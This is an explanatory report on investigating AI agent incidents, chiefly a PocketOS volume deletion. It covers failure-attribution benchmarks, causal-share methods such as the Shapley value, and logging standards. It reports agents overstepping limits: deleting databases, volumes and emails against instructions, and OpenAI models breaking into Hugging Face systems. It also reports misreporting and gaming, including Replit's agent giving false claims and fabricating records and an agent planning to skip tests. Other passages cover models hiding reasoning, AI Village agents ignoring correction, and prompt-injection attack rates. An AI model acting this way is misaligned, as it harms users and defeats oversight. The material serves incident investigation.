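Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The standard test, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several "agents" work together. These agents are separate components driven by a model, not separate companies. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. In the original study, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

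Later methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first turns the log into a graph showing which steps reused earlier results. The model then works backwards through the graph, checking each link against the log. Guo and colleagues have a model examine the points where one step takes information from an earlier one, and judge whether the later step used it correctly.

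*Who&When Pro* provides a much larger test set of 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, so the decisive step was known without asking annotators.

| Test set | Right agent | Right step | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% | Bakish and colleagues |
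| Who&When, hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| *Who&When Pro*, three kinds of system | 59.2% to 84.0% | 56.6% to 80.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, complete traces | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |

Much of the progress seems to come from better models. Given the raw logs of the automatically assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4 found the step in 20.6% of cases and the newer Opus 5 found it in 46.4%. With Bakish and colleagues' method, Opus 5 found the step in 55.2% of cases and came within three steps of it in 84%. That is accurate enough to help an investigator decide which part of a long trace to read first.

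The high scores on *Who&When Pro* warrant some caution, because an inserted error may stand out more than one the agent made itself. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of the 811 runs from one system, comparing two parts of the log was enough to identify the inserted step. They removed this information before testing, but a study that left it in could report accuracy that would be impossible in a real incident.

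Missing records make errors much harder to locate. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the full input they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with inputs, settings and system descriptions. A model identified the right step in 30% of cases when it had the full records, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Letting it rerun the system raised the figure to 33%. These results are from the easier version of the test, which also gives the model the correct answer to the original task.

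### Are the labels right?

All these percentages measure agreement with a label, and except in *Who&When Pro* the label is somebody's judgement. Chen and colleagues' annotators had a reliability score of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent before they discussed their differences, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable, because annotators can have different ideas of how the agent should have done the task. It attributes much of the models' apparent weakness to benchmarks that allow only one answer.

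Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such labels against a measurement. They took failed runs by coding agents and restarted the agent many times from successive steps. They used the share of restarts that succeeded as V(hₜ), the chance of success given everything up to step t. They define the loss at step t as V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step as the one with the largest loss.

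For one agent, they did this for 47 failed runs with 15,576 restarts. They also asked four frontier models to read each run and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, and the chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the models named. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 *successful* runs. A human annotator was much less likely to find fault with a successful run. However, the researchers checked 10 human-labelled steps, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them.

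Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the earliest mistake worth correcting need not be the step with the largest loss, and a reader can identify one correctly but not the other. The runs were also coding tasks in which failure meant failing a test. A deleted database may be an easier case, since the chance of a good outcome probably falls sharply at one command. Still, the study gives strong reason not to treat a plausible reading of a trace as a measurement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, go further, arguing that reading a finished transcript can never separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They would require researchers to run the agent again with the suspected cause changed.

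Software does better on the broader question of whether a failed coding run was the agent's fault or the result of a defective task. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators agreed almost perfectly on this (0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the best automated judge, which could run the code, reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to blame the task and construct plausible defences of the agent. An investigator who uses a model to read a trace should therefore expect it sometimes to report mistakes the agent didn't make and sometimes to invent excuses for the agent.

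### Three ways attribution fails

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by Australia's industry department, gives three reasons why it can be impossible to say which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete or scattered. The record may be complete, but the decisive step hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this last case *diffuse causation*, and say that one can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

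They describe these failures in systems that a single organisation runs, where someone has the authority to collect all the logs. Nobody has that authority at PocketOS, and the public record is incomplete.

Reid and colleagues are too optimistic in treating the second failure, like the first, as a matter of better record-keeping. Chen and colleagues' models had complete traces and could rerun the system, yet still missed the labelled step about two times in three.

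Elsewhere in their report, Reid and colleagues describe an incident that comes close to diffuse causation. In 2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist.

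By the usual definition, o3's invention is the decisive step, but the four days of searching also depended on the empty file, the agents' stored memories and their failure to accept correction. Similarly, in the PocketOS incident, the agent acted unreasonably when it deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, so the incident can be partly attributed to that action. But, as in the CAST analysis, most of the surrounding decisions seemed reasonable to somebody at the time.

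### What is an agent's account of itself worth?

An investigator with no trace may be tempted to ask the agent what happened, as Crane did. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had done the same nine months earlier, after Replit's agent deleted his database. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. The agent replied that it had deleted the database because it panicked when it saw empty query results.

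The agent's other claim was that a rollback would not work. This concerned Replit's hosting, so Lemkin could test it, and it was false. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed. The claim about panic concerns the agent's inner workings, and no log would confirm it. A person might say "I panicked" after such a mistake, and a model trained on human writing could produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic was involved.

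A model that explains its actions after an incident has only the transcript to go on. Shen and colleagues studied models in much the same position, and those models often found a mistake even in runs that had succeeded.

Whether a model points out an error also depends partly on where the error appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Chen, Su and colleagues showed models identical false claims under different labels. The rate at which models explicitly corrected a claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the label attributed it to a user, a tool or stored memory instead of the model's own thought.

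An agent's account can still provide leads, provided that an investigator checks each statement separately:

| Statement | What could check it | Value without the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS: the agent had rules against guessing and against destructive git commands | The system prompt and project rules | A good lead, since the model probably copied them from its input |
| PocketOS: it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume | The tool calls in the trace | A reasonable lead |
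| PocketOS: it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning written before the command, and repeated runs | Weak |
| Replit: a rollback would not work | Trying one | None, and it was false |
| Replit: it had panicked | No known test | None |

Investigators could also test the agent's confession by giving the PocketOS transcript to a different model and asking why it deleted the volume, as if that model had done so. If the second model produced much the same confession, the original would be little better as evidence than an outside reader's opinion.

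Reasoning that a model writes *before* it acts is better evidence, because the text becomes part of the input for what follows, but it still isn't a reliable record of causes. Reid and colleagues consider it well established that a model's written reasoning can suggest one strategy while the model acts on another. They still rate written reasoning among the best tools for monitoring agents, and point out that a model cannot do some tasks unless certain content appears in its reasoning.

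As an example of the value of written reasoning, Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning openly included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But they also cite a finding that penalising models for such reasoning can teach them to hide the behaviour. An investigator would therefore need to ask the model provider how it had trained the model before giving much weight to reasoning that shows no sign of cheating.

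An incriminating passage is generally stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the PocketOS trace shows that the agent identified the volume as part of staging before it issued the command, its later account becomes much more credible. Without such a line, the account could still be true, but only the agent's word would support it.

### What "the agent erred" establishes

In the PocketOS case, the statement establishes that the model requested an action that was outside its task and that nobody had ordered. This rules out some explanations, such as an employee ordering the deletion or Railway's server misreading a harmless command. With the full trace, an investigator could probably also say roughly where the run went wrong.

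Finding that the agent made an error does not establish that Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually prone to such errors. Another model with the same files and the same obstacle might have done the same, and Opus 4.6 might have stopped to ask on the next run. The finding also does not explain why the agent could access a token of that kind, or why one mistaken command was enough to leave car-rental customers without bookings the next day.

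A finding may not go far enough if it doesn't identify a specific change that would help prevent the error. "The agent misunderstood which environment the volume belonged to" leaves nothing to change, except perhaps for Anthropic, which would have to train for better judgement in general. Suppose the trace showed that the agent assumed the volume was in staging because nothing in its input or the API's replies indicated otherwise. Cursor could then have its scaffolding look up a volume's environment before running a deletion, and Railway could make its API refuse a deletion that doesn't name the environment.

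## Whether causation can be divided into shares

If Cursor and Railway could each have stopped the deletion, an insurer or a lawyer will want to know how much of the loss to attribute to each. The usual starting point is the *but-for test*, which counts a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

The model's request, the scaffolding that ran it, the exposed token and the server that accepted it were all necessary for the PocketOS deletion, so each fully passes the test. The test gives no basis for calling the token 40% of the cause and the request 20%. An analyst who used it to assign percentages would have to give each of the four factors 100%.

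The test fails differently when two factors were each enough to cause the harm. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the harm, so neither passes the test and the harm appears to have no cause.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, address this second problem with the example of an election won 11–0. No single vote decided it. But if five of the winner's supporters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote would have been decisive. Roughly, they count a factor as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some such change in the circumstances. Its *degree of responsibility* is

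1/(k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election scores 1/6, because k is 5. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the six scores 1. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

The PocketOS deletion is a case of joint necessity. Without the model's request, the volume would have survived with everything else unchanged, so k is 0 and the request scores 1. The scaffolding, the token and the server each score 1 for the same reason.

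In an invented case with two sufficient causes, an agent saves a confidential file to a shared folder. The integrator's default setting makes such folders public, and the deployer has separately given an outsider permission to open this one. Correcting the default alone would not have kept the file from the outsider, who would still have had the deployer's permission. The default becomes decisive only after one other change, removing that permission, so k is 1 and the default scores 1/2. The permission also scores 1/2.

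A log could change this result. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where the first rock shatters it and the second would have done so a moment later. The first throw scores 1/2 and the second scores 0. Likewise, if the harm is that the outsider actually read the file, and the log shows that they used the public link, the unused permission would score 0.

The two halves in the folder example add up to 1 only by coincidence. The scores of the four PocketOS factors add up to 4, and those of the eleven voters add up to 11/6. The score measures how close a factor came to being decisive, not its percentage of the damage. Despite its name, it also does not measure whether someone is answerable, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

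The score also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, admits that the score's definition is "naive" and imagines two voters, one with 8 votes and one with 3, who both back the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, the larger voter scores 1 and the smaller scores 0. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter scores 1/2, and would still score 1/2 with one vote against the other's thousand. Halpern considers giving factors different weights, which would require someone to choose them.

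### Replay as an experiment

Both measures assume that the investigator knows what would have happened without the factor. This is often easy to know for a server, because a delete request fails every time if its token lacks permission to delete. A model's choices vary from run to run, so the investigator has to find out by experiment.

In a replay, the investigator restores the recorded situation, including the task, the files, the prompts and a harmless copy of the outside service. The investigator runs the agent many times and counts the runs that end in the same harm, then changes one part and repeats the runs. The change might be a different model, scaffolding that asks for approval before a deletion, or a token with fewer permissions. The difference between the two rates of harm is an estimate of how much the original part added to the risk.

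Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as the same kind of difference:

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with that party's decisions neutralised)

They treat κ as a theoretical quantity that nobody can observe directly, and list replay among the ways to approximate it.

Measuring a low failure rate takes many runs. If 2 of 100 runs end in a deletion, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. Reliably distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes more than 1,100 runs of each version.

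The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. If a replay of PocketOS began just after the agent had found the token, a different model would start with a token it might never have looked for. The experiment would then measure how readily each model used a token, but not how readily it searched for one. Starting from the beginning of the task would measure both, though fewer runs might reach the situation that preceded the deletion.

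Even a perfect replay can only estimate how often a failure would occur, so it cannot show what would have happened in a single incident. If a safer model deletes the volume in 4% of runs, nobody can say whether it would have done so that Friday. Replay also cannot test a decision made in a meeting months earlier, and it works only if somebody kept the exact prompts and model version.

### How the order of counting changes the answer

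Suppose that investigators replay an incident with two models and two kinds of scaffolding. These figures are invented:

| Model | Scaffolding | Runs that end in the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer model | Strict | 0% |
| Incident model | Strict | 2% |
| Safer model | As in the incident | 4% |
| Incident model | As in the incident | 30% |

The incident combination is 30 percentage points worse than the safest one. To divide the 30 points, an analyst can start from the safest combination and change one part at a time:

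| Order of counting | Points for the model | Points for the scaffolding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the model first | 2 | 28 |
| Change the scaffolding first | 26 | 4 |
| Average of both orders | 14 | 16 |

The model provider would presumably prefer the first row and the integrator the second. The arithmetic is correct in both. The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging what each factor adds across every possible order.

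The model alone adds 2 points and the scaffolding alone adds 4. The other 24 appear only when the two are combined, and the Shapley value splits them evenly, 12 each. The even split comes from a rule of fairness, not from the experiment, and the parties could agree on a different rule.

The shares are also a poor guide to prevention. The scaffolding accounts for 16 of the 30 points, but stricter scaffolding would cut the failure rate from 30% to 2%. The safer model would cut it to 4%, so either company could have prevented most of the failures by itself.

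The Shapley value does reflect some differences that the degree of responsibility does not. Suppose a customer could have avoided a loss only with both an undo period and a warning from either the integrator or the deployer, and all three safeguards were missing. Each missing safeguard has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the undo period and 1/6 for each warning, because the customer could not have avoided the loss without the undo period. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this point with an example of the same structure.

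### Experiments with real models

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with OpenAI's production harness, or scaffolding, and system prompt instead of the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

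The finding is strong evidence that the software and instructions around a model can greatly change how dangerous it is. It doesn't show whether the harness or the prompt mattered, because OpenAI changed both together. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. The report also refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

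A 100-fold fall also does not mean that the model was 1% of the cause, because OpenAI's comparison corresponds to only the two rows of the invented table that have the incident model. A safer model might have behaved well even with the light prompt, in which case changing the model would have worked just as well as changing the harness.

A fuller set of combinations comes from Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*. They planted malicious instructions in the material that agents handled during 128 tasks, and measured how often the attack succeeded. They ran four models in each of three harnesses. These are the results for three of the models in two of the harnesses:

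| Model | Nanobot harness | OpenClaw harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.6% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.8% | 31.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 80.9% |

Suppose an incident involved Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw. This combination's attack success rate is 68.3 points higher than that of GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, and Shapley values divide the difference into 34.4 points for the model and 33.9 for the harness. If the analyst uses MiniMax M3 as the safer model instead, the difference is 54.1 points, with 39.0 attributed to the model and 15.0 to the harness. Changing the comparison model therefore lowers the harness's share from 50% to 28% for the same incident.

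The safest model cannot serve as a single baseline, because GLM-5.2 is the safest of the three in Nanobot but MiniMax M3 is the safest in OpenClaw.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison on everyday tasks, with 12 models, 5 harnesses and 53,100 runs. Agents broke a safety requirement in 15.7% of runs. Among the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model explained 75.5% of the variation in safety failures between model-harness combinations, and the choice of harness explained 4.7%.

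These figures depend on which models the researchers compared, so they can't be taken as the usual shares of model and scaffolding in agent failures. The model explained 95.7% of the variation in task success and the harness 0.36%. Among only the five best models, which were more alike, the figures were 65.6% and 16.5%.

A share of variation also differs from a share of causation. If none of the five harnesses had an approval step before deletions, the missing step would explain none of the differences between them, but it could still be a but-for cause of every deletion.

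Averages can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, and found that scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. One kind splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and loses the multiple-choice options. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffolding lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The tests measured answers to questions, though, so they don't cover the greater damage that an agent with an access token can do.

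*From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared the harness associated with each model's own family with a shared one, Inspect. DeepSeek's success rate was 4.4 points higher in its own family's harness, while GLM's was 6.8 points lower. The harness also changed how the agents failed. In one group of cases, GLM's overall failure rate was almost the same in both harnesses, but it acted too early in 66% of cases and failed to act in 1% in its own family's harness, compared with 29% and 37% in Inspect. Investigators who replay a deletion should therefore count deletions rather than all failures, since an agent that does nothing may fail its task but leaves the database intact.

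In other studies, the harness had a large effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that putting a model inside the DrugAgent harness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 72%, while some other harnesses made little difference or reduced compliance. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Because results vary this much, an investigator cannot apply a model's share from a benchmark to an incident with a different model, harness and task.

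### Why companies may still need shares

When several companies settle a claim, they have to divide one sum of money, and some rule for dividing it is better than none. The Shapley value is useful for this because the shares always add up to the total, factors that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.

An influential restatement of American law proposes dividing damages in two steps, first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches these steps. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, they also apply it to harms with more causes than were needed, where the but-for test is inconclusive.

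Shares might also encourage companies to take more care. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* compares the Shapley value with the NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Both gave the parties the best incentives, essentially because the victim received full compensation. Part of the paper's case for the Shapley value is that it satisfies desirable principles for dividing a loss. The incentive finding is a good argument for making the companies cover the whole loss between them, but a weaker one for any exact split.

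Shares are of limited use to an insurer, because it needs to predict future losses. In the invented example, an integrator that kept its scaffolding but switched from the safer model to the incident model would raise its failure rate from 4% to 30%. The insurer would want those two rates, and it could not work out either from the integrator's 16-point share.

Some researchers want to extend the division to everyone involved in building and running an AI system. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would apportion liability according to how specific each party's intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was, but he lists "who owes what share" among the remaining gaps. Hu and colleagues would give each party a share proportional to its causal contribution, if it could have foreseen the harm. The shares add up to 1, with any remainder going to institutions that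 could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. Their worked example names the parties that would carry some responsibility but calculates no percentages.

### What percentages can hide

Investigators can find that one company did more to cause an incident than they had thought without finding that another did less. Percentages cannot show this because they have to add up to 100. Suppose Cursor's records showed that a fault had disabled its software's check for destructive commands. Railway's missing undo period would have been just as necessary for the lost bookings as before, but Railway's percentage would probably fall.

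If causation were divided into shares, a company could improve its apparent record by finding more causes at other companies, without fixing anything of its own. Unlike causes, a fixed sum of money can be divided into shares, because every dollar that Cursor paid would be one that the others did not have to pay.

Shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the factors. If the four necessary conditions for the PocketOS deletion each count as one factor, the Shapley value gives 25% to each condition and therefore 25% to each company. If the analyst instead splits PocketOS's part into two decisions, storing the token in a file and letting the agent read that file, each of the five necessary factors gets 20%. PocketOS's share then rises to 40% with no new evidence.

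### When a number is warranted

Reporting a failure rate is justified when investigators have run enough replays to measure it and have counted the same harm that occurred in the incident. They should publish the rate for every combination they tested, because readers can see from the full table, but not from a single share, what each company could have prevented by itself.

A share is warranted when the parties have a fixed sum to divide and have tested every combination of the factors in dispute. They should agree on the baseline before they see the results. One defensible baseline is each product as its maker described it, which for Cursor would mean scaffolding with the guardrails it advertised. The parties should also report the range of shares that different orders of counting produce. If the share is 14 of the 30 points, with a range of 2 to 26, the split is largely a convention. If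 the range were 13 to 15, the separate effects of the model and the scaffolding would nearly add up to their combined effect, and the share would be informative about the system itself.

The PocketOS incident meets none of these conditions. Nobody has published a replay, so there is no basis for assigning Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS or Railway a percentage share. Investigators can still say which factors led to which harm, as the AcciMap shows for the exposed token and the missing undo period.

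## The records each company must keep

To replay the PocketOS deletion, investigators would need the exact text that the model received before it requested `volumeDelete`. Cursor's scaffolding assembled that text and Anthropic's servers received it, so both companies may have had a copy, and either may have deleted it by now. Investigators can only use records that companies had set up their systems to make before the incident, and only until the companies delete them.

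### Records by role

Ezell and colleagues link each kind of information to the causes it can help to test: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Their advice is for developers and deployers in general, but the table below divides the records among the four roles. Its last column follows their classification where that classification has a matching entry.

| Company | Record | Causal question it answers | Causes it helps to test |
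| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Exact model version and settings, such as temperature (how much the output varies) and random seed | Are investigators testing the same model that ran in the incident? | All three |
| Model provider | Full inputs and outputs | What information did the model have, and what did it request? | All three |
| Model provider | Written reasoning | Did the text before the request contain a false assumption? | All three |
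| Model provider | Safety-filter decisions | Did a filter miss the request, or flag it without stopping it? | System |
| Model provider | Log of service changes | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? | System |
| Integrator | Versions of the system prompt and scaffolding | Which instructions and checks were in force? | System |
| Integrator | Model routing | Which model answered at each step? | System |
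| Integrator | Shortened or dropped context | Had a rule or warning disappeared from the input? | System |
| Integrator | Tool definitions | How did the product describe each tool to the model? | Context |
| Integrator | Approval prompts and the replies to them | Did anyone have a chance to refuse, and what did the prompt show them? | System |
| Deployer | Tasks and written rules | Did the agent go beyond its instructions? | Context |
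| Deployer | Credentials granted or left within reach | How did the agent get the power to do this? | Context |
| Deployer | Human approvals, with names and reasons | What did the person who approved the action understand? | No entry |
| Tool supplier | Calls received, with their tokens and times | What did the agent send, and in what order? | Context |
| Tool supplier | Each token's issue and scope | What could the token do, and what did the customer see when creating it? | Context |
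| Tool supplier | State before and after each change | What did the command alter, and could anyone reverse it? | Context |

Few of these records help explain a cognitive error. In Ezell and colleagues' table, user prompts and tool documentation are relevant only to context, and scaffolding logs only to the system. The model's reasoning and outputs are relevant to both, and also to cognitive errors. A company that keeps the prompts but discards the outputs can therefore show what the agent was given, but not where it went wrong.

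Integrators could easily forget to record what their scaffolding drops from a model's context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so scaffolding often replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, which is called *context compaction*. AI Investigations, an open collection of case files and guides for investigating AI incidents, describes a case from February 2026 in which this may have mattered. An OpenClaw agent deleted large numbers of emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, although she had told it not to act, and it ignored commands to stop. The usual explanation, that compaction removed her instruction, is her own reconstruction, and nobody else has examined it. A copy of the conversation before and after each compaction would show whether the instruction was still there.

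The deployer's list of credentials has to include those it never meant to grant. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record how an agent gained access to a tool, such as through credentials from the user or developer, or through an account the agent created itself. A list of the credentials Crane had deliberately given PocketOS's agent would have omitted the token the agent used, so a useful record would also cover the files and tokens the agent could read.

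Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. At PocketOS, only Railway could do this fully. Cursor's software could log the command and the reply, but not the state of the volume's backups. This is a good reason to give the tool supplier duties of its own, which Ezell and colleagues do not propose.

A record of a human approval needs more than a timestamp and the word "approved". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about the human oversight that European law requires of some deployers. It says the evidence of oversight is not an organisational chart but a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

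None of the sixteen records explains why a company designed its product as it did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls for organisational records as well as technical ones, including design changes after release, documented safeguards, registers of accepted risks, and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions. This recommendation draws on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. These organisational records could fill the management row of an AcciMap, where the entry for Anthropic is "nothing published". All four companies would need to keep them.

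### Joining the records

Each company normally labels the same event differently. Cursor records a session, Anthropic a model request and Railway an API call. Hu and colleagues argue that existing records are designed around failures of single components and are therefore too coarse to trace a cause across several parties. More detailed records at each company would not be enough, because an investigator also has to match one company's entries with another's.

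The most direct link between the companies' logs is a shared *trace identifier*, a random number that the first program in a chain generates and every later program copies into its own log. The Model Context Protocol reserves three message keys for such information: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. `traceparent` identifies the whole trace and the step that made the call. An agent's software can attach it to a tool request, and the tool supplier can log it alongside the action.

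The link works only if both sides use it. According to Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, a guide from a maker of tracing software, the agent's side and the tool's side produce separate traces by default. To join them, a developer has to pass the trace metadata from one side to the other.

Such an identifier would probably not have reached Railway on 24 April, because PocketOS's agent did not use the protocol. An investigator would have to match the logs by token, volume identifier and time. That is easy for a single deletion, but it would be much harder if the agent had shared the token with a deployment script and sent hundreds of ordinary requests.

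Matching records by time requires synchronised clocks. Suppose that a developer approves a command on a laptop whose clock is five seconds fast, and the server executes the command two seconds later. In the merged log, the approval appears three seconds after the execution, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the scaffolding asked too late and blame the integrator. Web servers normally include the time in their replies, so if the trace preserved the full reply, the investigator could measure the difference between the clocks and correct for it.

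The records also need *pinned versions*, meaning exact identifiers for the model, system prompt, scaffolding and tools. A product name is too vague, because a provider can update the model behind it and an integrator can route some steps to a different model. Ezell and colleagues recommend a change log for each new model version, covering the data, feedback and learning methods behind the update as well as changes to the scaffolding. A version number identifies the software, but investigators can run the agent again only if someone has kept a working copy.

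Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the logs. AI Investigations reports that Replit's agent fabricated records in the July 2025 incident, which contaminated the evidence of its own actions. The paper advises investigators to establish early whether an agent could write to its own record. PocketOS's agent could run terminal commands on a company machine, so it may have been able to alter any log stored there, although nothing suggests that it did.

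Companies usually protect the log from the agent by sending entries straight to a separate store for which the agent has no credentials. The logging software can also add a *hash* to each entry, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so hashes protect better against tampering by the agent than by that company. Regularly depositing the latest hash with another company would make tampering by the company harder too.

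### Technical standards

The most developed common format for agent logs comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record what they do. In OpenTelemetry, a *span* is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model, and a *trace* is a set of linked spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields a span should contain when a program starts or calls an agent.

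| Field | Status in the conventions | Use in an investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of operation; name of the AI provider | Required | Shows what kind of step this was and which service handled it |
| Agent version; conversation identifier | Required when available | Fixes the software version and ties the steps of one session together |
| Model requested | Required when available | Shows which model the integrator asked for |
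| Model that responded; temperature | Recommended | Shows which model answered, and supports a replay |
| Random seed | Required if the request includes one | Supports a replay |
| System instructions; chat history | Opt-in | Shows what the model knew when it acted |

The two model fields are useful because they can differ. In the conventions' examples, a program requests `gpt-4` but the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version. An investigator who knew only the requested name might test the wrong model.

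The provider field is less reliable. It records the software's best guess, which may not be the company whose model produced the response, because several services accept requests in the same format and some forward them to other firms' models. An investigator who relied on this field alone could question the wrong company.

The opt-in fields are the biggest weakness for investigations. Unless a developer switches them on, a log can follow the conventions and still omit every word the model read. It might show that the agent called a model forty times and then ran a command, but not why. Leaving these fields off by default is sensible for privacy, since the text can contain anything in the user's files, but it means an investigator learns little about what records a company has from hearing that it follows OpenTelemetry.

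OpenTelemetry also labels the conventions "Development", meaning they may still change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The fields in the table predate the move. Two companies could therefore adopt the conventions but use different versions.

OpenTelemetry is meant to help engineers observe running software, whereas an investigator needs proof of what a record contained and that nobody has changed it since. AI Investigations, last reviewed in June 2026, found no standard for preserving the state of an agent's session, the contents of its input when it failed or the tool calls it made. The international bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a general standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, but such a standard does not by itself settle how four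 companies should link their records of one agent.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duties to keep AI logs, but only for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification and the selection of job applicants. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU product law.

Article 12, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring its operation. Article 19, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's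 *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the sections containing Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing the text of those articles. The sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Guides that still give August 2026 as the start date are outdated. The EU postponed the sections partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late.

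Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Integrators change their prompts and scaffolding often, so many agents could lose this exemption quickly, but the amended article sets no threshold for a significant change.

The legal minimum is much narrower than what researchers recommend:

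| | EU AI Act, once it applies | Ezell and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems | High-risk systems only | AI agents in general |
| Who keeps records | The system's provider (here, the integrator) and the deployer | Developers and deployers |
| What they record | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, plus times and identifiers |
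| How long | At least six months, subject to other law | A default period, longer for risky uses and when an investigation needs it |
| Status | Binding | Voluntary |

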